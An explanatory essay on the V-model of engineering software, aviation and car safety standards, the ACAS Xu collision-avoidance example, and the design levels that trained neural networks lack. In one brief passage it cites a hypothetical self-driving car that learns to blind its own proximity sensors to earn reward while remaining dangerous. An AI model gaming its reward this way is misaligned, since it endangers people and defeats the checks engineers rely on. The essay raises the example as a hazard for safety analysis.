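# The V-model's missing design levels in trained neural networks

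## What is the V-model, and what is written down at each of its levels?

The V-model is a diagram of how engineers develop software and other complex systems. The left arm of the V contains written specifications, from what the product must do at the top down to how its smallest parts must work. At the bottom, programmers write the code. The right arm goes back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies, and each test checks the work against the specification at the same level on the left. Standards for aircraft and car software follow this pattern.

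The V-model depends on someone having written the design documents between the requirements and the code. An automatic procedure called training produces a neural network, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence, and leaves its makers with requirements and code but no written account of what the inner parts are supposed to do. How much they lose depends on what the design documents do in ordinary software.

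### Down the left arm and up the right

The requirements are at the top left of the V and state what the product must do as seen from outside, but not how it must do it. The architecture is one level down and lists the modules, the job of each one, and the data that pass between them. Unit design is below the architecture. A unit is the smallest piece of a program that testers can run by itself, often a single function, and its design gives the inputs, outputs and logic in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Architecture and unit design are the design levels. They come between requirements and code, and describe in writing what the parts must do and how they combine.

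Testing uses the same documents in reverse order. In a unit test, a tester runs one unit alone and compares its output with the unit design. In an integration test, the tester combines units that have already passed their unit tests and compares their joint behaviour with the architecture, mostly to check that each unit sends data in the form the next one needs. A system test checks the whole product against the requirements. Many versions of the V add an acceptance test at the top, in which future users judge whether the product meets their needs. Since each test depends only on its document, the team can plan it as soon as the document exists, before there is any code.

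Reviewers check the left arm too, by comparing the architecture with the requirements and the unit design with the architecture. They look for refinement, which means that the upper level permits everything the lower level permits. If a requirement allows a right turn at either of two rates, a design that always picks the faster rate refines it, but one that sometimes turns left does not. To keep these comparisons manageable, the team records links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that implement or check it, a practice called traceability. Shishko and Chamberlain, in *Management Issues in Systems Engineering*, describe the thinking behind the left arm as divide and conquer, in which engineers split a complex system into smaller and smaller pieces until each is simple enough to deal with.

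Boehm's *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979), a conference paper, is an early treatment of these checks. Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz presented the "Vee" to systems engineers at a conference in Chattanooga in October 1991. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2024), an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, gives their description, in which the Vee starts with the users' needs at the upper left and ends with a system that users have validated at the upper right. The German government developed its own V-Modell, a standard for running public IT projects, around the same time.

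The order in which a team writes things matters less in the V-model than whether the finished documents and tests match. Software developers who prefer short, repeated cycles of work have long complained that the V is rigid, and they are right that real projects do not go straight down one side and up the other. SEBoK's *Vee Life Cycle Model* puts a series of plans, specifications and products at the core of the V. The team "baselines" each of these, meaning that it freezes an approved version and controls every later change, and it can repeat this process many times.

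People often confuse verification with validation. Verification checks that a product meets its specification. Validation checks that the product, or the specification itself, serves the purpose people actually have. Boehm expressed the difference as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? Most checks on the V are verification, because they compare one document with another, or running code with a document. The check at the top of the V is validation, because only people's needs are left to compare with. A product can pass every verification step and still fail validation if somebody wrote down the wrong requirement.

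### The levels in aircraft and car standards

DO-178C is the main guidance on software for commercial aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote it jointly and published it in December 2011 as part of a series that began in 1982. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, which carries no obligations. At each level above E, the developer must show that a list of objectives has been met. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 63 at Level C.

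The chain of documents starts with the system requirements that the aircraft's designers assign to software. From these the developer writes high-level requirements, then an architecture and low-level requirements, then source code, which a compiler turns into executable object code, the instructions that the machine runs. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski tells Wong that high-level requirements express the intended behaviour at the software's boundary, while low-level requirements are detailed enough for programmers to write code directly from them. Despite their name, low-level requirements in DO-178C are therefore what the V-model calls unit design.

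The software's DO-178C level determines how much of this chain the developer must check. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the American aviation regulator, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the developer shows that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and that the object code complies with the high-level requirements, with little to show in between. Level C adds the design levels. The low-level requirements must comply with the high-level requirements, the source code with the low-level requirements, and the object code with both sets of requirements. Level B adds a few objectives and a good deal of independence, meaning that someone other than the author makes certain checks. Level A adds more objectives and more independence.

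Holloway and Graydon also noticed that this argument is about correctness, although its conclusion is about safety. Correctness doesn't generally imply safety, since software can do exactly what its requirements state and still be dangerous. The argument works in aviation because a separate safety process feeds into the requirements, and developers must pass any requirement they introduce themselves back to that process for assessment. DO-178C covers verification in great detail but leaves to others much of the question of whether the requirements are right.

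ISO 26262 is a standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and its sixth part covers software. The stages ISO lists for that part follow the V almost exactly: safety requirements, architectural design, unit design and implementation, then unit verification, integration and verification, and testing of the embedded software. The current edition is ISO (2018). It has been due for revision since July 2025, and there is a working draft of its successor.

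| Level of the V | DO-178C (aircraft) | ISO 26262, part 6 (cars) | Test that answers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | High-level requirements | Software safety requirements | System test |
| Architecture | Software architecture | Software architectural design | Integration test |
| Unit design | Low-level requirements | Software unit design | Unit test |
| Code | Source code, executable object code | Software unit implementation | None; the code is what the tests run |

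### A collision-avoidance system as ordinary software

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu, or ACAS Xu, is a good example to follow through the levels because engineers have built it both as conventional software and, experimentally, with neural networks. It monitors the traffic around a drone and issues an advisory when a collision threatens. It is part of the ACAS X family, the successor to the system that large airliners carry now. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) fill 1,810 pages in two volumes, and RTCA published the American edition in the same month. Equipment manufacturers must also comply with DO-178C.

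The first volume contains the goals and the required performance. One goal is to give a pilot timely and effective guidance for keeping safely apart from other traffic. That goal is too broad to check with a single test. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives several narrower statements, written for research purposes, and one of them serves as the requirement here: if the other aircraft, the "intruder", is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right". The horizontal part of the system has five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

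In the second volume, the design, EUROCAE divides the software into a module that detects and tracks nearby aircraft and a module that identifies threats and produces guidance. The threat module has a vertical part for climbs and descents and a horizontal part for turns. The volume gives the algorithms in the programming language Julia, with a commentary, but manufacturers may implement them in other languages.

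At the heart of the horizontal part is a very large table of numbers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it works. Seven variables define an encounter:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's own
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
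- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers divided the range of each variable into steps, which produced a grid of 120 million possible situations. For each situation, the table holds one score for each of the five advisories, or 600 million scores in total. To calculate them, the designers modelled an encounter as a series of moves with uncertain outcomes, penalised both collisions and disruptive alerts, and had a computer work out the best course from every situation, a method known as dynamic programming. Each entry still has a plain meaning because it rates one advisory in one situation.

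The unit that reads this table is short. A member of the ACAS X team told the Flight Safety Foundation that once a second the software reduces the surroundings to a few state variables and looks up what each possible action would cost. (Some versions hold costs, with the lowest number best. Julian and colleagues use scores, with the highest best.) If s stands for the situation, a for an advisory and Q(s, a) for the score in the table, the rule is:

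best advisory = the a for which Q(s, a) is highest

A real encounter rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the unit uses the nearest one. Because sensors are imprecise, the full system considers several candidate situations at once, weights the scores in each, and picks the advisory with the highest total.

For a unit test, a tester might supply a made-up table with rows for intruders at 1,000 and 2,000 feet, then ask about one at 1,400 feet. The unit must choose the 1,000-foot row and, if "strong right" has the highest of the five scores there, return "strong right". The expected answer comes directly from the unit design, so the tester doesn't need to know anything about aviation.

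The integration test connects the tracking module to the threat module. Suppose the tracker reports angles in degrees while the table uses radians. Each module could pass its own tests, but together they would look up the wrong rows. Only the architecture shows which module is wrong, because it specifies the form in which the tracker must pass the angle.

For the system test, the tester simulates an intruder closing from the left, runs the whole system from sensor input to advisory, and checks that the advisory is "strong right". EUROCAE supplies a test suite with files of expected results for manufacturers to match. Engineers also measure performance over many simulated encounters. Over 1.5 million encounters, Julian and colleagues found that the probability of a near mid-air collision with the table-based system was about 1.5 in 10,000.

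Validation revealed a problem that none of these tests would have caught. The table often produced a turn advisory, then "clear of conflict", then another turn advisory within the same encounter, so the system announced the end of a threat that was still there. The reading unit worked correctly and the scores were the best ones for the designers' goals, but those goals were incomplete. The designers added the goal of keeping the probability of such split alerts low, and changed the scores.

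### Replacing the table with neural networks

The table's one practical drawback was that it took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something that would run on older computers, and they put the comfortable limit at about 120 megabytes. Ordinary compression wasn't good enough. Decision trees, which sort situations by a series of threshold questions, gave a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations when limited to 100 megabytes. A neural network matched the table more closely and took up far less space.

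A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each layer consists of nodes, or neurons, and each node holds a single number. To compute it, the computer multiplies every number in the previous layer by a factor called a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The ACAS Xu networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer holds the inputs, the last holds the outputs, and the layers between them are called "hidden".

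Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has one input, two hidden nodes and one output, and that always returns the number it receives. The weights into the hidden nodes are 1 and −1, and so are the weights out of them. An input of 3 makes the hidden nodes 3 and 0, and the output is 3 − 0 = 3. An input of −2 makes them 0 and 2, and the output is 0 − 2 = −2. With other weights on the same four connections, the network would compute something else. Networks of the same shape differ in their weights and biases, which are together called parameters.

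For a network of useful size nobody can choose the weights by hand, so engineers find them by gradient descent. They start with random weights and a collection of examples, each an input with its desired output. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The computer then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

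new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has a single weight w and turns an input of 2 into 2w, when the desired output is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a real network means doing this for all the weights at once, repeatedly, with many examples.

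Julian and colleagues trained the network on examples from the table, with each grid situation as an input and its five scores as the desired outputs. With plain squared error as the loss, the network reproduced the scores well but matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often so close that a tiny error swaps them. When they increased the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating any other, agreement rose to between 90 and 94%. The resulting network had about 600,000 parameters, took four days to train and fitted into 2.4 megabytes. Its choice differed from the table's in about 2% of all situations.

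It was also 50 times slower than looking up the table. So the researchers divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 nodes and about 11,000 parameters, and the system runs only the one it needs. (Katz and colleagues mathematically proved some properties of a prototype set, whose networks had 300 hidden nodes each.) After further adjustments to the training, Julian and colleagues compared the 45 networks with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters. Near mid-air collisions were slightly rarer with the networks, at 1.45 per 10,000 encounters against 1.47 with the table. Advisories that reversed the direction of a turn were somewhat more common, at 3.1% against 2.7%.

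The networks have stayed experimental, and the EUROCAE standard of 2020 still relies on lookup tables. The main change in the experimental version is that a network replaces the table. The network produces the same five scores that the table held, and the same short rule picks the highest.

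## What does each design level add to the evidence that software is safe?

Design documents take time to write and check, and a developer could skip them and only test the finished product against its requirements. DO-178C comes close to allowing this at Level D, but not at the stricter Levels A to C.

### The refinement argument

If the code does only what the design permits, and the design permits only what the requirements permit, then the code does only what the requirements permit. In symbols, let R be the set of all behaviours that the requirements permit, D the set that the design permits, and C the set that the code can actually produce. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", the argument is:

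C ⊆ D and D ⊆ R, therefore C ⊆ R

Take the ACAS Xu requirement that the advisory is "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A simplified design for the table-based version might consist of these statements:

- The tracking module reports the intruder's position and course correctly.
- In every row of the table for a near intruder approaching from the left, "strong right" has the highest score.
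- The reading unit returns the advisory with the highest score in the row for the current situation.

Before anyone writes code, a reviewer can see that the statements together imply the requirement. (Encounters at the edge of the region need more care, because the nearest row may lie outside it.) Engineers then check each statement separately. They test the tracker and the reading unit, and they can use a short program to check the rows of the table.

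Both premises are necessary. Holloway and Graydon point out that if the high-level requirements don't refine the system requirements, software can satisfy them perfectly and still fail to do its job. Both premises are also uncertain, since they usually rest on reviews and tests. If an engineer gives each a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 2%. Each added level is another place for a mistake, so it is worth having only if it simplifies the checks enough to reduce the total doubt.

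### Why smaller checks are cheaper

Suppose a program has five independent parts, and 100 test cases cover each part. A tester who has a design for every part needs 500 cases, plus some checks that the parts exchange data correctly. A tester who has only the requirements and the whole program can't tell which combinations of cases matter, and there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, of them. At 1,000 tests a second, the 500 cases take half a second and the 10 billion take almost four months. A sixth part would add 100 cases to the smaller total and multiply the larger one by 100.

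Even one small component can have too many cases to test. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show that such a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. The checker has to use the internal structure, so the designer has to provide one that is useful for checking.

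Dijkstra had already tried this on a whole operating system. *The structure of the 'THE'-multiprogramming system* (1968) describes how six people, working about half time, built it in levels. A clock and a magnetic drum could each interrupt the processor at unpredictable moments. The group put the clock and the sharing of the processor at level 0 and the drum at level 1. They tested level 0 thoroughly before adding level 1, and after that they could ignore the clock, to the point that one tester forgot it existed. Without separate levels, they would have had to consider every odd sequence of the two interrupts, and Dijkstra wrote that the number of relevant states "would have exploded". This is a designer's account of his own fairly small system, and testing was still going on when he wrote it. His claim that the result would be flawless was therefore a prediction, but his explanation of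 why the cases stayed few is convincing without that claim.

The saving depends on the parts being independent. Suppose two of the five parts share memory, so that what one does in each of its 100 cases depends on which case the other is in. Those two parts now need 100 × 100 = 10,000 cases between them, and the total rises from 500 to 10,300. If all five parts affect one another like this, the total is back at 10 billion. Johnson and Butler make a similar point in *Design for Validation*, where they consider reliability analysis practical only when few components interact and their interactions are simple to model.

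Engineers therefore put barriers between parts, such as hardware that stops one program from writing to another's memory. In aviation this is called partitioning. Even for Level D, Holloway and Graydon list an objective on the integrity of the partitioning, and the developer has to produce an architecture that defines the partitions.

The interface descriptions must also be complete, because a unit test can only check what the description contains. In *A Rational Design Process*, a paper on how to document software, Parnas and Clements (1986) recommend that an interface specification include the programs that other modules may call, the data passed to and from them, every effect visible from outside, limits on timing and accuracy, and what happens when something goes wrong. If the ACAS Xu architecture gave the units for the intruder's angle but not how old the measurement may be, the tracker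 might send an angle that is three seconds old, and the threat module might treat it as current. Both modules would pass their unit tests, and the 500 cases would miss the fault.

The checks on each part have to be strict as well. Dijkstra estimated that if each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. A program with 100 parts, each 99% likely to be correct, therefore has about a 37% chance of being correct.

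### Locating faults, finding extra functions and limiting rechecks

When a system test fails, the tester knows only that an output was wrong. With an architecture, the tester can compare the data at each interface with the specification and look for the first place where they differ. The fault is probably in the part that produced those data. When a new failure appeared in the Eindhoven system, the group could look first at the level it had just added. Dijkstra reported about one coding error per 500 instructions, and the group located each one within ten minutes at the machine.

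System tests are poor at finding unintended function, which is behaviour that no requirement asks for, because nobody writes a test for something that no document mentions. Suppose a programmer left a workshop routine in ACAS Xu that silences all advisories after a certain odd sequence of inputs. A system test would reveal it only if the tester happened to hit on the sequence. But a reviewer who follows the traceability links upwards from the code will find a routine that nothing in the unit design accounts for. (Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, can also draw attention to it.)

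A design also limits how much engineers have to check again after a change. Parnas and Clements recommend a guide to the modules and their responsibilities, so that a maintainer who is new to the system can find the ones that a change affects. They also recommend a table of which programs "use" which others, where program A uses program B if A can be correct only when a correct B is present. After changing B, engineers can follow the table to find every program that the change might affect. If B still meets its old specification, those programs should still work, since they relied only on that specification. In the five-part example, engineers who rewrite one part then have to check only its 100 cases and the interfaces. Without the design, they would have to recheck all 10 billion combinations.

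### How far testing the whole product can go

All of this would matter less if enough testing of the finished product could show that it was safe. Statistics gives a limit on what such testing can show. Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure, that the trials are independent, and that their inputs are typical of real use. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance, set

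(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who has seen n trials without a failure can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, because with any higher rate, n trials without a failure would have been less than 5% likely. After 1,000 such trials the limit is 0.3%, and after a million it is 3 in a million.

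The most commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is not an absurd demand, because it amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The figure officially excludes software faults, but they argue that a figure based on an analysis of the real risk would have to cover every kind of failure, including design faults.

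By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support the figure. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would cut this to 34 years. If a failure occurred and the programmers fixed it, the tester would have to start again to get the same assurance about the new version, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli reached a similar result by calculating the average test time before the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, that time is 10 billion hours, which would take over a million years testing one copy, or 114 years testing 10,000 copies at once.

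Butler and Finelli also examined ways round the problem, such as extrapolating from how fast a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough for the ten-hour flight after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures.

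Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that measuring how often versions fail together doesn't solve the problem, because at these levels of reliability it would take as long as testing the whole system.

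Faster testing does help in some cases. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure is only 1.3 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so at the same testing speed the wait is over a million years. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then about other things, such as whether the program that judges each output as right or wrong is trustworthy.

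Their 1993 paper also contains a striking result about what a clean test is worth to someone who has no other information. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the software will run another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 0.1% chance that it will run a million. An observer who starts with strong grounds for confidence can end with more, but the test adds little. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the software has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, the observer essentially has to believe before testing that it will run that long.

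A careful design can supply some of those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini mention proofs that one stage of development is consistent with the next, and they favour designs whose parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. They don't think these are enough to reach one failure in a billion hours. A proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Even if the best design practice did produce software that reliable, they argue, nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time. Design levels therefore give engineers a reason to believe that software is correct and a way to look for mistakes, but not a failure rate.

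### Designs written after the fact

Parnas and Clements, who favoured design documents, thought that nobody had ever designed software in the way the V-model assumes and that probably nobody ever would. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Many details come to light only during programming, and some of them force the designers to go back. Requirements change for outside reasons, and companies reuse code from other projects because it is cheaper. They wrote that even the small examples in textbooks are polished versions of what happened.

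They advised teams to "fake it" by following the ideal process as closely as they can and finishing with the documents it would have produced. They compared this with mathematics, where the first proof of a theorem is often tortuous and mathematicians publish a cleaner one later. Readers want to know whether the theorem is true, which doesn't depend on how it was discovered.

The refinement argument supports them, because it needs C ⊆ D and D ⊆ R to hold for the finished code and documents, whichever came first. Someone still has to check that the code and documents match, since a document written after the code can easily be inaccurate if its author wants to describe the program as it should have been.

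Parnas and Clements criticized documents that programmers write as an afterthought, because by the end of a project the main decisions seem too obvious to write down, and programmers record only the small details they are afraid of forgetting. In the process they recommend, the team writes the documents during the project, marks the gaps, and doesn't treat a decision as made until it is documented. After each change, the team corrects every document the change has made wrong. It also records the alternatives it rejected and why, which an ideal process would not require.

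Their evidence that this is worthwhile is a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, an American military aircraft. Years after the software entered service, the organisation that tested it still used the document to choose its tests, and maintainers used it to describe what a change must and must not affect. This is a single case, from people who were promoting the method, and it concerns requirements rather than a design level. It does show that engineers will keep using a document if it is good enough.

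A document written afterwards can only describe structure that the program has. Parnas and Clements had in mind programmers who divided their work into modules with separate jobs, even if they worked in a messy order. If a program has no such divisions, an accurate description of it has to include all the interactions among its pieces, and the tester again has to check the 10 billion cases. Engineers who reverse-engineer old, undocumented software face the same risk.

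### Is there evidence that prescribed documents make software safer?

The refinement argument explains how design documents could make software safer, but little is known about whether standards that require them have that effect in practice. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about how to find out. The two NASA researchers, who also reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, compare relying on such standards to an unplanned experiment. Developers build the software and discover only later whether it is safe, usually without collecting the data needed to determine whether the standard helped.

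Graydon and Holloway are not convinced when defenders of the standards point to aviation's excellent safety record, because careful developers might produce both good documents and safe software without either causing the other. Several participants at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Nor has anyone properly measured the correlation between conformance and safety. Serious accidents are rare, and companies keep their defect records confidential. There are also stories of lenient assessors, so two products that conform to the same standard may have been checked quite differently. A method that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

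The standards give little help in answering this question. Holloway and Graydon often found no reason in DO-178C or its supporting material why a group of objectives should be enough to establish its conclusion, so they could only assert in their reconstruction that it was. An earlier edition sets no numerical targets for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods of estimating them don't deserve enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's summary was that since nobody can prove the required failure rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". In 2011, they still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work. For instance, nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

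Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, replies that counting failures is the wrong test, because if a standard works, neither late testing nor years of service should reveal any faults. He proposes treating the work that standards require as grounds for confidence that the software has no faults at all, and predicting its future operation from that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini likewise came to see good practice as evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail because of one, however long it runs. Under the earlier formula for a clean test, the chance of running without failure keeps falling as operating time increases.

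Someone still has to justify the 90%, perhaps by citing a method's success on every previous project. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give only 11/12, or about 92%, assuming the new project is just like the old ones. Rushby offered his theory as something to test by experiment, so it is a proposal for how to get the evidence and is not itself evidence.

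Other critics would put less weight on prescribed documents and more on the claims the documents are meant to support. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state explicitly what they claim about a system, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least some cases, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Neither proposal removes the need for a design level, because developers still have to support their explicit claims about a large program, and the test counts are the same whether or not a standard requires the documents.

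The critics are right that nobody has shown how much safer prescribed documents make software on average. This doesn't refute the refinement argument, which is about a particular product whose documents and code match. Design documents that nobody has checked carefully add nothing to the evidence. Even when code, design and requirements match perfectly, the requirements themselves may be wrong, and Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defects in requirements are a bigger problem than defects in code.

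## Which levels are missing when a network is trained?

The researchers who replaced the ACAS Xu table with neural networks finished with requirements, examples, a loss formula, a plan of layers and nodes, a file of weights, and a program to run the result. Most training projects produce a similar collection, and each item has some relation to the V-model, but the collection includes no account of what the inner parts of the network do. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

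### What a training project leaves behind

A trained network still has requirements at the top of the V. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning fits the standard for car software, and includes the example of a component that must "identify pedestrians". Engineers can trace that requirement to the hazard of a car hitting someone, whether the component is programmed or trained.

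The team then writes a data specification describing which examples to collect. For the pedestrian detector, it might require photographs taken at night and in rain, and photographs of people in wheelchairs or half hidden by parked cars. Reviewers can check the specification against the requirement, and the photographs against the specification. Salay and colleagues therefore accept that this part of the work may fit the V. But the specification covers only the photographs, and a programmer could not use it to work out how to recognise the people in them.

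The loss is also closer to a requirement than to a design. It scores the network's outputs but doesn't specify what values the hidden nodes should hold. When a network learns by trial and error, a score called a reward plays the same role. Engineers can get either one wrong, just as they can get a requirement wrong. Salay and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that loses reward for driving too close to other cars. It learns to exploit weaknesses in its own sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is, which earns it a high score even though it is still dangerous.

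The weights, which training produces, and the inference code, which runs the finished network, are at the bottom of the V. Inference code is ordinary software, and its specification is the formula from the first section. A tester can run the toy network that returns whatever number it receives and check that an input of −2 gives −2. If the tester changes the last weight from −1 to 1, the same input should give 2, because the network now removes minus signs. The inference code is equally correct in both cases. Testing it shows whether the computer evaluates a network properly, but not whether the network is a good one, since even random weights would run without an error message.

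The training program is also ordinary software, so engineers can check that it computes gradients and updates the weights correctly. Salay and colleagues warn against treating training as verification. A trained model is correct by construction for its training examples, within the limits of the model and the learning procedure, but this gives no independent check on anything else.

| Product of the project | Place on the V | What engineers can compare it with |
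|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Top | The needs of users and the hazards |
| Data specification | Beside the requirements, because it covers only the examples | The requirements |
| Training data | Beside the requirements | The data specification |
| Loss or reward | Beside the requirements, because it scores only behaviour | The requirements |
| Network architecture | Bottom, as the fixed shape of the program | Limits on memory and speed |
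| Weights | Bottom | The requirements and the examples, by running the whole network |
| Inference code | Bottom | Its own requirements and design, as with any program |

The design levels between the requirements and the weights are missing. In the refinement argument, the sets R of permitted behaviours and C of actual behaviours both exist, but there is no design D between them. A short program could check that "strong right" has the highest score in every row of the ACAS Xu table that covers a near intruder on the left. When a network replaces the table, whether this holds depends on the combined effect of some 11,000 weights, and nobody has written smaller statements about groups of weights that would together imply it.

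The size of the gap depends on how much of the system the network replaces. In ACAS Xu it replaces one component, so the tracker, the reading unit and the interfaces keep their written designs. The table it replaced is still available for comparison. By contrast, Salay and colleagues discuss a network that other researchers trained to steer a car directly from raw sensor data, with no separate modules for detecting lanes or planning a path. This "end-to-end" approach removes both design levels. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage it, and note that in some cases it needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture.

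### Why a network architecture is not a software architecture

The gap is easy to miss because "architecture" has two meanings. In ISO 26262 it means a hierarchy of software components and the interactions between them. In machine learning it usually means the number of layers, the number of nodes in each and the connections between them. A small ACAS Xu network, for example, has five inputs, six hidden layers of 45 nodes and five outputs. From this a programmer can work out that the 17th node of the third hidden layer receives 45 numbers and contributes to 45 others, but not what the node is for, because the engineers never gave it a task.

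The 45 ACAS Xu networks share this architecture and differ only in their weights, yet each replaces a different part of the table. Salay and colleagues call the layers and connections a "generic execution layer" because training implements the required function.

A node's position within a hidden layer carries no meaning. If an engineer swaps two nodes in the same layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 45 nodes has 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, equivalent orders. The architecture can't reserve the 17th node for intruders on the left, because nothing in it distinguishes the 17th node from the 18th.

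After training, some group of nodes might do a recognisable job. Salay and colleagues doubt that an assessor could rely on this, because a slightly different training set can lead to an arbitrarily different internal structure. Even with the same data, training can produce sets of weights that differ greatly in structure but behave alike, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Retraining can also change every weight, so engineers can't limit their rechecks to one part, as they could in the five-part program. Salay and colleagues give no measurements of how much the structure changes in practice, so their argument shows why stability needs evidence, but not that every retrained network has a new internal structure.

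### Which methods in the car standard stop working

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists software development techniques and how strongly it recommends each one for four classes of risk, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 for the unit level and 41 for the architecture. They assumed that programmers would write the architecture in the usual way and use machine learning only inside units. They then judged whether each of the 34 unit-level techniques would still work.

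About 40% of the techniques, or roughly 14, did not apply at all. Most of those that worked unchanged treat the unit as a black box. One example is testing inputs at the boundaries of their permitted ranges. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately damage a component to see how the system responds, also worked unchanged, although it requires access to the inside. An engineer can break a network's connections or change its weights at random without knowing what those connections or weights do. Other techniques needed adapting. In a walk-through, for example, people go through the code together step by step, and they can't do that with a network whose steps they don't understand.

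The 40% figure gives every technique the same weight, although losing some of them matters little. For example, a ban on using the same variable name for more than one thing makes no sense for a network, which has no such names. But the ban was meant to make code clear enough for people to notice mistakes, and that purpose still matters. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should require techniques by their intent, for instance any accepted way of increasing clarity, so that developers have to find a substitute. It isn't obvious what substitute would provide that clarity for a network with 11,000 weights.

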